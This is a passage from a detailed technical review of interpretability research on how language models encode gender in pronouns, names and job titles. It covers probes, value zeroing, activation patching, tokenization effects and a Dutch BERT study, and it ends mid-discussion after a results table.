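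Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify a token and its neighbours from the token's vector. Accuracy fell sharply in the early layers only on the last token of a name or of a word with several tokens. If a probe detects gender in a later layer at the last token of "Neil Young", it is therefore probably not using the token "Neil", although the vector may still identify the person.

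A stricter design would use different nouns for training and testing, such as "waiter" and "waitress" for training and "brother" and "sister" for testing. If the probe still succeeded, the vector of "betrayed" would have to carry something that "waitress" and "sister" have in common, because the probe could not rely on a memorised list of nouns. In *Test Harder than You Train*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021) applied a similar idea to grammatical relations in BERT. They trained probes on words at most two places apart and tested them on words more than four places apart. Accuracy was at most 62%, compared with up to 85% for probes trained on all distances.

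## How a pronoun's vector takes up gender from earlier words

To predict "she" rather than "he", a model needs gender information from the earlier text at the pronoun's position. This information could come from the word for the person the pronoun refers to, or from whichever gendered word is nearby. Klafka and Ettinger's sentences contain no pronouns, so they cannot be used to tell which.

### Matching gender and tracking the person

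Sorodoc, Gulordava and Boleda (2020), in *Probing for Referential Information in Language Models*, trained a probe to find the word that a pronoun refers to. They used two left-to-right models trained on the same text, an LSTM (a recurrent network like those in ELMo) and a Transformer. For each pronoun in a set of OntoNotes texts, the probe received the last-layer vectors of the pronoun and of the 60 tokens before it. It applied the same learned transformation to every vector, took the dot product of the pronoun's transformed vector with each of the others, and chose the token with the highest product. Any token from an earlier mention of the same person or thing counted as correct. In a passage about Yeping Wang, for example, "Yeping", "Wang" and an earlier "she" are all correct for a later "she".

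The probe was right in 75.9% of cases with the Transformer's vectors and in 64.8% with the LSTM's. A simple rule that picks the closest earlier token with the same form as the pronoun is right in 61.3%, so the probe does only slightly better than this rule when it uses the LSTM's vectors.

Much of this success comes from matching gender and number. For "he", the Transformer probe mostly chose "he", "his" or "him". When it chose a noun for a singular pronoun, the noun was singular 98.7% of the time. To find out what happens when matching helps less, Sorodoc and colleagues looked at texts in which another pronoun within the 60 tokens refers to someone or something else:

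| Pronouns for someone or something else | Share of cases | LSTM | Transformer | Random pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 74.9% | 81.8% | 100% |
| At least one | 74.1% | 61.3% | 73.8% | 32.0% |
| At least one of the same number | 37.2% | 55.7% | 65.3% | 26.6% |
| At least one of the same form | 10.3% | 39.7% | 49.1% | 20.3% |
| At least one of the same gender | 4.8% | 40.9% | 48.6% | 15.7% |

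The last column is the accuracy of picking one of the available pronouns at random. With a competitor of the same gender, the Transformer probe was right only 48.6% of the time, which is still three times the random score. Sorodoc and colleagues conclude that the models can tell people apart to some extent. But the random score is a weak standard, because the random choice includes pronouns that gender or number would rule out. A probe that matched gender and then guessed would also beat the random score, and favoring closer pronouns might raise its accuracy further.

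Their other experiment is better evidence. They took pairs of identical pronouns, such as two occurrences of "she", from anywhere in a document and trained a probe to predict whether both refer to the same person. The probe could not rely on gender, because it is the same in both pronouns. At equal distances in the text, pronouns for the same person had more similar vectors than pronouns for different people, and after training this difference was much larger in the Transformer than in the LSTM. But similarity fell so quickly with distance that two mentions of one person far apart were on average less similar than two nearby mentions of different people. The vectors therefore hold some information about who the pronoun refers to, but less strongly than they hold its form and position.

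### Two nouns and one pronoun in BERT

In the sentence "The person believes that the politician loves himself", "himself" refers to the politician. If "him" replaces "himself", it refers to the person. Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, used about 1,800 sentences of each type to test whether BERT's vector for the pronoun reflects its antecedent, the noun it refers to. The antecedent is the closer noun for "himself" and the farther one for "him", so a vector that always reflected the closer noun, or always the farther one, would match the antecedent in only one of the two sets.

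They compared patterns of similarity between sentences instead of training a probe. They took BERT's last-layer vectors for the pronoun in 200 sentences and calculated how much the vectors differ for every pair of sentences. They then did the same with artificial vectors, which they made by joining the GloVe vector of the pronoun to the GloVe vector of its antecedent. If BERT's pronoun vectors reflect the antecedent, sentences with similar antecedents should have similar pronoun vectors, and the two sets of differences should correlate. For comparison, they built artificial vectors from the other noun in the sentence and from a random noun that is not in it. The correlations over 100 samples were as follows:

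| Pronoun | Antecedent | Other noun | Random noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Himself" type | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.663 |
| "Him" type | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.691 |

The antecedent fits best in both sets, and all the differences are statistically significant. But the other noun also fits clearly better than a random one, by about two thirds as much as the antecedent does. BERT's pronoun vectors thus take up information from both nouns, and only somewhat more from the antecedent. The comparison uses the noun's whole GloVe vector, so it does not show how much of this information is about gender, which nouns such as "person" and "politician" do not indicate.

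Lepori and McCoy also tried a probe that used a word's GloVe vector and BERT's vector for the pronoun to predict whether the word was the antecedent. It did no better than always answering "no", which is right 87% of the time. The probe was linear, so it could only add a score for the word to a score for the pronoun's vector. If "person" outscored "politician" in one sentence, it did so in all of them. The probe's failure is therefore not evidence against BERT. The probe of Sorodoc and colleagues multiplies the two vectors, so it can detect a match between them.

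### Several cues for the same person

In both of these studies the models can see the pronoun, and "she" marks a gender whatever the earlier words are. To measure what the earlier words contribute, researchers have to hide the pronoun. Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) did this with Wikipedia biographies in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* A biography is mostly about one person, so it usually contains several cues to the same gender. In their example about the actor Ron Masak, the model has to predict "his" in the last sentence, after the cues "Ron", "Masak", "actor" and "He".

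They tested the smaller versions of BERT and GPT-2. For BERT, they replaced the last pronoun with a mask token and studied its vector. For GPT-2, they cut the text off before the pronoun and studied the vector from which the model predicts the next word. The test set has 287 texts for each number of cues from two to six, and the first two cues are always the person's first and last names.

Amirzadeh and colleagues ran every test on the original models and on versions they had fine-tuned (trained further) to predict the pronouns in 2,525 similar texts. Fine-tuning raised BERT's accuracy from 86.6% to 97.8% and GPT-2's from 66.7% to 77.9%. They attribute BERT's higher accuracy mainly to the words after the pronoun, which GPT-2 cannot use. They analysed only texts where the model predicted the pronoun correctly, so the results for the original GPT-2 leave out about a third of the texts.

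### Value zeroing

To find out which cues shape the vector at the pronoun's position, Amirzadeh and colleagues used value zeroing, a method that Hosein Mohebbi and others introduced in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023). In each attention head, a token's value vector is the product of its own vector and the head's learned matrix, before weighting. Value zeroing measures how much one token contributes to a target token in a given layer:

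1. Run the layer as usual and save the target's output vector x.
2. Run it again with the other token's value vector set to zero in every head, and save the target's new output vector x′.
3. Calculate the cosine distance between the two, 1 − cos(x, x′).
4. Repeat this for every token in the text and divide each distance by the total, so that the scores sum to one.

The method changes only the token's value vector, so the attention weights stay the same. Removing the token from the layer's input would also remove its key, and because the weights sum to one, the other tokens would receive more weight. A change in the target's vector could then be due to either the missing token or the increased weight on the others.

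An example shows why the weights alone can mislead. Suppose the target's vector is (1, 0) and a head gives "she" and "piano" a weight of 0.5 each. The value vector is (0, 2) for "she" and (0.2, 0) for "piano". If we ignore the feed-forward block and the rescaling, the output is (1.1, 1). Without "she" it would be (1.1, 0), a cosine distance of 0.26 from the full output. Without "piano" it would be (1, 1), a distance of only 0.001. The two words have the same attention weight, but nearly all the change comes from "she".

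*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tests value zeroing on BERT with sentences in which one word determines whether a masked word is singular or plural. Raw attention weights identified the decisive word less well than random scores did. The score that value zeroing gave the decisive word in each layer correlated at 0.65 with how well a probe could read number from that layer, compared with 0.10 for raw attention. Value zeroing was worse at predicting how much the model's answer would change if a word were blanked out of the input, with a correlation of 0.26, but none of the other methods did better.

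In the biographies, the two models gave nearly opposite results. From the middle layers on, the vector at BERT's mask token drew mainly on the earliest cues, which were the first and second in the original model and mainly the first in the fine-tuned model. GPT-2 drew most on the later cues and least on the first. This pattern began in the early layers and was strongest near the final ones. Fine-tuning increased the role of the last cue. The raw attention weights showed no such pattern in either model.

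BERT's preference for the first cue does not depend on that cue being a name. When Amirzadeh and colleagues removed the last name and replaced the first name with "he" or "she", the results hardly changed in either model. Order may still not be the reason for either model's preference. The first cue in a biography is usually also the subject of the first sentence, which may be why BERT favours it, and GPT-2 may favour the last cue because it is closest to the pronoun.

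### Value patching

Value zeroing measures how far the target's vector moves, but the movement need not have anything to do with gender or affect the prediction. Amirzadeh and colleagues therefore also used value patching. This is a form of activation patching, in which researchers replace an internal vector with one from another run and measure how the output changes. (*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) applies activation patching to change a patient's gender in a generated medical text.)

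For each biography, they wrote a copy with the opposite gender. "Ron Masak" became "Amy Willinsky", "actor" became "actress" and "He" became "She". They chose replacement names with the same number of tokens, so that every token in the original had a counterpart in the copy. They ran the model on the copy and saved the value vectors. Then they ran it on the original text, replaced the value vector of one token in one layer with the saved one, and recorded the probability of the correct pronoun. The score is the drop

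p − p′

where p is the probability before the replacement and p′ the probability after it. If the probability of "his" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 when the value vector of "Ron" is replaced, the score for "Ron" in that layer is 0.3.

The results agree with those of value zeroing. Replacing the first cue reduced BERT's confidence the most, whereas replacing later cues had more effect on GPT-2. The exception was texts with only two cues, where replacing the first cue affected GPT-2 more than replacing the second. This is to be expected, because the cues in these texts are just a first and a last name, and a surname indicates gender only if the model has learned about that particular person. Amirzadeh and colleagues do not report a similar exception for value zeroing, perhaps because a surname can change the target's vector for reasons unrelated to gender.

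### What the preferred cue may have collected

With both methods, gender information attributed to one cue may come from another, which affects the comparison between the models. BERT's tokens exchange information in every layer, so by the middle layers the vector of "Ron" may contain gender information from "actor" and "He". Value patching does not fix this, because the copy changes all the cues at once, and the saved vector for "Amy" may include gender information from "actress" and "She". In GPT-2, "Ron" cannot take up anything from "He", but the last cue can take up gender information from all the cues before it.

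It is therefore safer to say that BERT takes gender from the position of the first cue than that it relies on the first word itself. One could test the words by changing a single cue and leaving the others as they are. The cues would conflict, but the prediction would show which word has the most influence.

A large test of model predictions fits the same contrast, although it involves two people instead of one. In *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) wrote short texts that introduce someone with a pronoun, for example an accountant with "her". Up to five sentences about another person with a different pronoun follow, and the model then has to choose the accountant's pronoun in the last sentence. People get this right almost every time. Adding a single sentence about the other person reduced the models' accuracy by 34 percentage points on average.

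Left-to-right models got steadily worse as the number of these sentences grew, mostly because they repeated the other person's pronoun. With five sentences, Llama-2-70B was right 37% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Encoder models did worst with one sentence and partly recovered with more. One of them, MosaicBERT, reached 87% with five. *GRUFF* (2026) reports a similar contrast in German, where encoder models did worst with two such sentences.

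The encoder models' higher scores do not show that they track which person each pronoun refers to. As Gautam and colleagues point out, the correct answer in their data is always the first pronoun in the text. A model that gave more weight to the first cue, as BERT seems to in the biographies, would score well without connecting the pronoun to the accountant.

### Middle layers in ALBERT

The middle layers were also important in ALBERT, an encoder model related to BERT, in a test that was not about gender. In *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) used pairs of sentences such as "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful" and the same sentence with "available" instead of "successful", which makes "he" refer to George instead of Paul. They masked the pronoun and had the model choose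 between the two names. They then swapped the vector of one token in one layer between the two sentences and measured how much the model's preference changed.

Swapping the vector at the word that differs had a strong effect in the early layers, which began to fade around layer 9 (the last layer is 11). Swapping at the masked pronoun had an effect from layer 6 on, and swapping at the two names had one from layer 9 on. Some of the information passed from the word that differs to the pronoun through other tokens, such as a comma. Value zeroing of the direct link between a cue and a pronoun would miss this indirect information.

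In another version of the sentences, only the choice between "wasn't" and "weren't" indicated the right answer. From about layer 7, the masked pronoun then had a larger effect than any other position. Agreement in gender is probably closer to this version, because the model can match the pronoun to a cue without any knowledge of phone calls. Both results come from 58 sentence pairs that ALBERT answered correctly.

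### Newer and larger models

Later studies ran related tests on newer left-to-right models, but none of those described here repeats the biography test with several cues for the same person. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, studied models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and found attention heads in which "he" draws on "John" and "her" on "Mary". Where the model predicts the next pronoun, other heads draw on mentions of the people that pronoun will refer to. The experiments vary number ("her" or "them"), so they do not show how these heads handle gender.

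Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, used the texts of Gautam and colleagues to separate three influences on the predicted pronoun. In one text, a technician goes by "they" and a customer then goes by "she", while the stereotype for technicians is "he". The model can follow the pronoun given for the technician, the most recent pronoun or the stereotype. For each influence, the researchers searched for the part of a given layer's vector that carries it. They then replaced that part with the same part from the model's run on another text and checked whether the prediction changed as expected.

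They searched six models in this way, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and found all three influences in each. In the best layer for each influence, the prediction changed as expected in 60% to 100% of cases. For Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 of 32 was best for all three. For Qwen2.5-7B, layer 7 of 28 was best for the stereotype and layer 14 for the other two. For OLMo-2-7B, the best layers given in the paper's text differ from those in its tables.

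The part for the technician's own pronoun overlapped with the part for the stereotype, while the part for the most recent pronoun was distinct. This suggests that a contextual gender signal and a stereotype association can share some of the vector's directions, which would make them hard to separate.

How much each influence matters is less clear. Trinley and colleagues combined the three in a simple formula and compared its predictions with those of ten models. The similarity was 0.915 to 0.995 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they conclude that the most recent pronoun and the stereotype matter most. But a formula with only the technician's own pronoun still scored at least 0.86 for nine of the ten models, so this measure hardly distinguishes between the explanations. Their tests of single heads are more informative. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing one head that tends to copy the most recent pronoun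 raised accuracy on 50 texts from 46% to 90%. A preference for the last cue, as in GPT-2, can therefore depend on very few parts of a model.

In translation, a few heads also carry gender from a pronoun to a job title. In *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) tested three translation models based on Llama 2 and Gemma 2 on pairs of English sentences that differ only in "he" or "she". The pronoun determines the gender of a job title in the Italian, French or Spanish translation. For each model, they ranked the attention heads by how much weight they give the pronoun while the model produces the job title. They switched off the highest-ranked heads and recorded which article the model preferred, such as "il" or "la" in Italian. They included only sentence pairs that the model had translated correctly.

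Switching off between 4 and 17 heads, less than 3% of the total, often changed feminine articles to masculine ones but rarely the reverse:

| Model | Feminine to masculine | Masculine to feminine |
|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct (Llama 2) | 74% to 79% | 4% to 10% |
| GemmaX2 (Gemma 2) | 50% to 52% | 5% to 8% |
| TowerPlus (Gemma 2) | 19% to 28% | 1% or less |

Switching off randomly chosen heads had almost no effect, so raw attention weights were useful for choosing candidate heads here, although they had shown no pattern in the biographies. The asymmetry fits a male default, in which the model produces a masculine form unless it gets the signal from "she". Manna and colleagues add that masculine gender may instead reach the article through other parts of the model. Amirzadeh and colleagues averaged their scores over male and female subjects, so their results would not show a similar asymmetry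 in BERT or GPT-2.

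## First names whose gender score shifts with an occupation

In the translation models that Manna and colleagues tested, a job title takes its gender from "he" or "she". Gender information can also move from a job title to a name, although the title states no gender. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, studied this in four left-to-right models from 2024: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. Both women and men are named "Jody". After "Jody is a nurse", the vector for "Jody" lies further toward female, and after "Jody is a comedian" it lies further toward male.

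### A gender direction from nine pairs of words

An and colleagues scored the names using a gender direction built from nine word pairs: "she" and "he", "her" and "his", "woman" and "man", "herself" and "himself", "daughter" and "son", "mother" and "father", "gal" and "guy", "girl" and "boy", and "female" and "male". The pairs come from a list of ten used in earlier work on static embeddings. They left out the tenth, "Mary" and "John", so that the direction would not depend on first names, the words they wanted to score.

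For each word, they took 3,000 sentences from English Wikipedia and added copies of its counterpart's sentences with the word swapped in. "She" therefore occurs in 3,000 sentences of its own and 3,000 that originally had "he", and vice versa. They averaged each word's vector over these 6,000 sentences, so the sentences' topics affect both averages about equally.

The next step is to find what the pairs have in common. For each pair, An and colleagues calculated the midpoint c of the two averages and subtracted it from both:

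she − c and he − c, where c = (she + he) / 2

If "she" averages (3, 1) and "he" averages (1, 1), the midpoint is (2, 1), and subtracting it from each gives (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The gender direction g is the first component of a principal component analysis of all 18 results. The two results from each pair are opposites, so their average is zero, and subtracting that average during the analysis cannot remove the difference that all the pairs share.

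The first component accounts for 32% to 42% of the variation, depending on the model. Nine pairs can produce at most nine components, so equal shares would be 11% each. For comparison, the first component for ten pairs of random words, such as "book" and "vase", accounted for 18% in Llama. The pattern is weakest in Mistral, where the first component accounts for 32% and the second for 22%.

### 470 names in the same sentences

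An and colleagues then tested whether this direction also separates female from male names. They chose 470 first names from US records, from names that almost only men have to names that almost only women have. They put every name into the same 240 Wikipedia sentences and averaged its vectors. The sentences contribute about the same to every name, so a difference in score between two names is mainly a lexical gender signal. (Presenting the names without a sentence is another way to isolate this signal.)

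They trained probes on 70% of the names and tested them on the rest, so a probe could not succeed by memorising names. A name counts as female if most people who have it are women. This is true of 255 of the 470 names, so a probe that always answered "female" would be right about 54% of the time. One probe received the full vector, and others received only its projection on a single direction:

| Model | Full vector | First component | Second component | Random direction |
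|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 50.8% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 58.4% | 55.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 55.5% | 56.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 49.1% | 55.6% |

A single number thus does about as well as the whole vector, except in Mistral. In OLMo and Phi it does better, although a projection cannot contain more information than the vector it comes from. With several thousand numbers per vector and only about 330 names to train on, the full-vector probe probably learns accidental patterns that do not hold for new names.

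The gender score is still a rough measure of the gender a model associates with a name. An and colleagues also asked each model whether a person with a given name is male or female, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. These probabilities correlated with the US records at 0.78 to 0.91. The gender scores correlated with them at only 0.40 in Mistral, 0.44 in Phi, 0.65 in Llama and 0.68 in OLMo. One reason may be that some of a name's gender information lies along directions that the nine pairs do not capture. Another may be that some names are split into several tokens. An and colleagues average the vectors of a word's pieces, and if they did this for names too, the average for "Marybeth" includes the vector of its first piece, which is computed without the rest of the name.

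### The name before and after the occupation

The context test used prompts such as "Question: Jody is a nurse. Is Jody male or female? Answer: Jody is", with all 470 names and 28 occupations, from rapper to dietitian, inserted. In the collection of online biographies that supplied the occupations, 10% of rappers and 93% of dietitians are women.

The experiment compares the gender scores of the first two mentions of the name. The first mention comes before the occupation, so its vector is the same whether Jody is a nurse or a comedian. The second comes after the occupation and can be influenced by it, but the model has not yet read the words "male or female", which show that the question is about gender. If the second mention's score depends on the occupation, the model must have applied the job's gender association to the name before being asked about gender.

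The two mentions also differ in ways unrelated to the occupation. The second follows the word "Is" and repeats a name the model has already read. An and colleagues therefore included a neutral baseline with the same structure, "Jody is a person". The difference between the score after "nurse" and the score after "person" comes from the noun.

In all four models, names' gender scores shifted toward the gender of most people in the occupation, however strongly or weakly the name was associated with women. The probability of the answer "female" changed in the same way. An and colleagues plot the shifts but do not give an average size, so it is hard to say how large they are compared with the differences between names.

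The occupations in this test, such as "nurse", are associated with a gender only by stereotype, whereas "waitress" in Klafka and Ettinger's sentences states the gender. When the stereotype association reaches the name, a lexical gender signal on one word becomes a contextual gender signal on another. The size of the shift depends on how strongly the model associates the job with women or men and on how much of that association attention passes to the name, and the test cannot separate the two. A small shift after "journalist", for example, might only mean that the model does not strongly associate journalists with either gender. Testing "Jody is a mother" and "Jody is a father" would show how far a name's score shifts when the sentence states the gender.

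The paper does not state which layer the vectors come from. It cannot be layer 0, where a name's vector cannot vary with the occupation, but any of the 32 layers above it in each model would fit the description. The experiment is good evidence that an occupation can change a name's gender score, but it does not show in which layer this happens.

### Why ambiguous names seem to move more

According to An and colleagues, the occupation affects names with a strong gender association less than ambiguous ones in every model except OLMo. They base this on the probability of the answer "female", and a probability scale can produce this pattern by itself.

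Suppose a model treats the name and the occupation as independent evidence. In the biographies, 91% of nurses are women, which is odds of about 10 to 1. The occupation then multiplies the odds of "female" by ten, whatever the name. For an ambiguous name that belongs to women half the time, the odds go from 1:1 to 10:1, and the probability of "female" rises 41 percentage points, from 50% to 91%. For a male name that belongs to women 1% of the time, the odds go from 1:99 to 10:99, and the probability rises only 8 points, from 1% to 9%.

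The smaller movement of strongly gendered names is therefore weak evidence that the occupation has less effect on their vectors. A better test would compare the shifts in gender score for the two kinds of names directly, or convert the probabilities to odds.

The same reasoning may explain why OLMo is an exception. In the plots, its probabilities with an occupation in the prompt lie roughly between 0.2 and 0.6, whereas the other models' probabilities span nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. In the middle of the scale, the same change in odds shifts the probability by a similar amount for every name, including names with a strong gender association. OLMo is also the only one of the four models not trained to follow instructions, which may be why its probabilities stay closer to the middle.

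### From a gender score to a predicted occupation

An and colleagues also tested whether a name's gender score helps explain biased predictions. They used 270 biographies for each of the 28 occupations, half of them about women, with blanks in place of names and gendered pronouns. They put each of the 470 names into each biography and asked the model for the person's occupation, which took about 3.6 million prompts per model. For one dietitian, Llama wrongly answered "personal trainer" when the name was Duc, Hunter or Dakota, even though the biography mentions "becoming a new mom". It answered "dietitian" when the name was Ivory, Laquinta or Bonnie.

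For each occupation, they calculated two correlations across the names. The bias coefficient relates the share of women among people with a name to how often the model gets the occupation right, so it is positive if the model does better with female names. The internal coefficient relates the name's gender score, at its last mention in the prompt, to the probability that the model gives the right occupation. If the gender score reflects what causes the bias, the two coefficients should be similar.

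Across the 28 occupations, they correlated at 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral. Some of the results for Llama show how far apart they can be:

| Occupation | Women in the biographies | Bias coefficient | Internal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 93% | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Nurse | 91% | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Journalist | 50% | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Professor | 45% | 0.04 | −0.50 |
| Accountant | 37% | −0.10 | −0.42 |
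| Pastor | 24% | −0.55 | −0.65 |

Llama recognises nurses much more reliably when they have female names, but the gender score hardly predicts this. For professors, the score suggests a clear advantage for male names, but there is almost none. Someone who used the score to look for bias would therefore miss it for nurses and overestimate it for professors.

The correlation between the coefficients was higher in OLMo (0.86) and Phi (0.90), but these models also showed less bias, with bias coefficients ranging from −0.29 to 0.32, compared with −0.70 to 0.76 in Mistral.

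Some agreement between the coefficients is likely even if the model does not use the gender direction. Female names have higher gender scores on average, so if they make "dietitian" more likely for any reason, the gender score and the probability will tend to rise together. An and colleagues conclude only that the score partly explains the bias, and they did not alter the names' vectors to test whether the score is a cause.

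A name's influence on the output also depends on the task. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026), six models chose between two first names to fill a gap in a sentence. Across 300,000 responses, gender affected the choice more than age, popularity or race did, and the bias varied strongly with the sentence. *It's How You Ask* added "Sign off as" and a common male or female name to requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. The name's gender had no significant effect on the length or complexity of the reply, whereas a writing style more common among women led to simpler language. The sender's gender is of little use in drafting an email, but a model asked about someone's occupation may rely on stereotypes.

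### Sign-off names and a puzzle at layer 0

*It's How You Ask* suggests that the effect is missing because the model encodes the gender of the name but does not use it. The evidence that it encodes gender comes from the probe on Llama-3.2-3B, which did best at layer 5 and was at chance at layer 0. However, according to a footnote, results are from GPT-4 unless otherwise stated, so the paper apparently tested the replies of one model and probed another.

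The result at layer 0 is surprising, because a probe could simply learn the 20 names, which are the ten most common for each gender in the 1990 US census. Each name occurs about a hundred times in the 2,068 messages the probe had to learn from. Dilution is an obvious explanation, because the name is only a small part of the average that the probe takes as input.

But dilution cannot explain why a second probe, which had to detect the style of the message, was also at chance at layer 0. The email requests in the style more common among women contain about nine hedges each, such as "maybe" or "I think", and those in the other style contain about three. At layer 0, the average of the token vectors depends only on which tokens a message contains and how often. Since the two styles use different words, their averages should differ enough for a probe to tell them apart easily. At layer 1, the style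 probe's accuracy was 0.962.

The design described in the paper therefore does not explain the chance accuracy at layer 0, and the paper gives no other reason for it. The probes may actually have read a single position that holds the same token in every message, such as a closing marker. Its layer-0 vector would be identical for all messages, so every probe would be at chance there. From layer 1 on, attention could bring in information about the wording and the name. This conjecture fits the results of both probes.

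The interpretation of the probe's accuracy after layer 0 also depends on which vector it read. If it read the average, the gender signal must come mostly from the name's own vector, because the name is at the end and the tokens before it cannot contain information from it. The rise up to layer 5 would then be a lexical gender signal that the early layers make easier to read. If the probe read a closing marker, the same rise would be a contextual gender signal, which the marker picks up from the name. Either way, the result at layer 0 is not evidence that the input vector of a common first name lacks gender.

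### Names in one piece and names in several

A single curve for all names may also hide differences between common and rare ones. In *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models*, Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu (2023) compared the 200 most frequent and 200 least frequent names in US records, using a GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned to answer questions about social situations. At each layer, they measured how similar the names' vectors were to each other. Similarity was low in the first two layers and rose in the middle ones. In the last layer, the vectors of rare names were less similar to each other than those of frequent names.

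Jeoung and colleagues take this to mean that rare names absorb less of their context. They reason that names in the same kind of sentence should become more alike as they absorb context. But the way GPT-2 splits rare names into tokens could also produce the result. Frequent names such as "Mary" and "James" are single tokens, whereas rare ones such as "Windfield" consist of two or more. GPT-2's last layer prepares the prediction of the next token. After "Mary", this is the next word of the sentence, which is much the same for any common name. After the first piece of "Windfield", it is the rest of the name, which differs from name to name. If the vectors for rare names included these first pieces, they would differ more in the last layer regardless of how much context they had absorbed.

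After fine-tuning, the frequency of the names had no significant effect on accuracy in GPT-2, BERT or RoBERTa (a successor to BERT). Answers varied slightly more among rare names than among frequent ones, with differences of about 1% to 2% in the measure of agreement. The gender of the names made no significant difference. The study compares how similar names are and does not measure their gender at any layer, but it suggests that a layer-by-layer probe for gender could give different curves for common and rare names, since a model has to combine the pieces of a split name before it can add learned information about that name.

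Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, also break up female names more often than male ones. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter register against the vocabularies of 12 tokenizers. Only 4,052 names are a single token in all 12. Among 7,469 of the more frequent names, 49.8% of male names are a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 25.7% of female names. After adjusting for frequency and length, the odds of being a single token were still 3.4 times as high for male names.

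This gives a probe a way to score above chance without detecting gender. A probe that labeled names "male" if they are a single token in at least one tokenizer, and "female" otherwise, would be right for 49.8% of the male names and 74.3% of the female ones, or 62% on average. A similar shortcut would work in each model, because male names are more often single tokens in all 12 tokenizers. The probes of An and colleagues were right 66% to 77% of the time with the full vector, so some of that accuracy could come from the number of tokens. An and colleagues mention frequency and tokenization as known influences on how models treat names but do not control for them. Their gender direction is less exposed to this problem because it comes from differences between common words such as "she" and "he", which are usually single tokens. The projection onto that direction did about as well as the full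 vector in Llama and better in OLMo and Phi, which suggests that the shortcut was not the main source of the accuracy.

Nayeem and Rafiei also compared whole and split names inside the models. They used 200 pairs of names matched by gender, race, frequency and length, in which one name was a single token and the other was two or three. In contexts such as a fellowship application, they read the probabilities of adjectives such as "excellent" and "promising" from an intermediate layer of three models, including Llama-3.1-8B. The probabilities differed systematically between whole and split names in all eight combinations of gender and race. They do not attribute this to the splitting alone, because single-token names may also have been more common in the models' training text, which they could not observe.

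## A Dutch model in which "she" often fails to change the job title's vector

A job title's vector can hold two conflicting gender signals. In "De vrouw is een loodgieter" ("The woman is a plumber"), the plumber is a woman, but "loodgieter" is stereotypically associated with men. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Jonas Klein, Chiara Manna and Eva Vanmassenhove used sentences like this to test which signal prevails in a Dutch BERT. On the gender direction they used, the job title's own association nearly always prevailed.

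### Dutch job titles with and without a female ending

Many Dutch job titles have two forms. "Verpleegster" means a female nurse, and "verpleger" is the unmarked form, which used to be the male one. Speakers in the Netherlands now often use unmarked forms for women too, while female forms remain more common in Flanders.

"Verpleger" is therefore not quite equivalent to the English "nurse". If writers call many female nurses "verpleegster", "verpleger" will refer to men more often than the share of men in nursing would suggest. A Dutch model could then associate "verpleger" with women less strongly than an English model does "nurse".

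Klein and colleagues trained a 12-layer BERT from scratch on 508 Dutch books, about 26 million words in total, so they knew exactly what was in the training text and could save the model at many points during training. This is much less text than the roughly 3.3 billion words Google used to train the original BERT. A weakness in using context could be due to the small amount of text and might not occur in larger models.

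### A gender direction from words such as "mother" and "father"

At each saved point, the researchers collected final-layer vectors of words that state gender, such as "moeder" and "vader" (mother and father) or "koningin" and "koning" (queen and king). The paper's text mentions 60 pairs, but its table lists 31, with up to 200 occurrences of each word and nearly 10,000 in total. They left out "zij", which means both "she" and "they", and "haar", which means both "her" and "hair". They then trained a linear probe to separate the female vectors from the male ones. The probe's weights w are the gender direction, and the score of a vector x is w·x, which is positive on the male side.

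Each word appeared only in the training data or only in the test data, so the probe could not succeed by memorising words. Similar words may still have helped it, because "grootvader" (grandfather) could be a test word while "vader" (father) was a training word. Accuracy started at about 50%, exceeded 68% by the end of the second pass through the books, and levelled off above 92% after the twentieth of 100 passes.

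The direction depends on more than one number in the vector. The best of the 768 numbers alone gave an accuracy of 77%, but without it the probe still exceeded 92%. Klein and colleagues also trained a separate probe on each number. Many of these probes correctly classified most of the male words, while several correctly classified fewer than 10% of the female ones. The researchers infer that male gender is spread widely over the vector, as a kind of default, and that female gender is concentrated in fewer of its numbers.

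A simpler explanation is possible, because about 52% of the training vectors belonged to male words. A probe that reads a number with no gender information would do best by always answering "male", which is right for every male word and wrong for every female one. Such numbers could therefore account for some of the asymmetry. Repeating the test with exactly as many female vectors as male ones would show how much.

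### The job decides the side

The test has 5,148 sentences, each made up of a subject such as "zij" (she), "de tante" (the aunt) or "de man", followed by "is een" ("is a") and a job title. Klein and colleagues call a job stereotypically female if women held more than half of those jobs in Dutch employment statistics for 2024, and stereotypically male otherwise. For each sentence, they checked whether the job title's final-layer vector fell on the side of the subject's gender.

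It did so in 82.5% of the sentences that fit the stereotype and in 43.7% of those that go against it. These averages combine female and unmarked forms, which behave very differently:

| Subject | Form of the job title | Fits the stereotype | Goes against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Female | 97% | 83% |
| Woman | Unmarked | 60% | 9% |
| Man | Unmarked | 93% | 40% |

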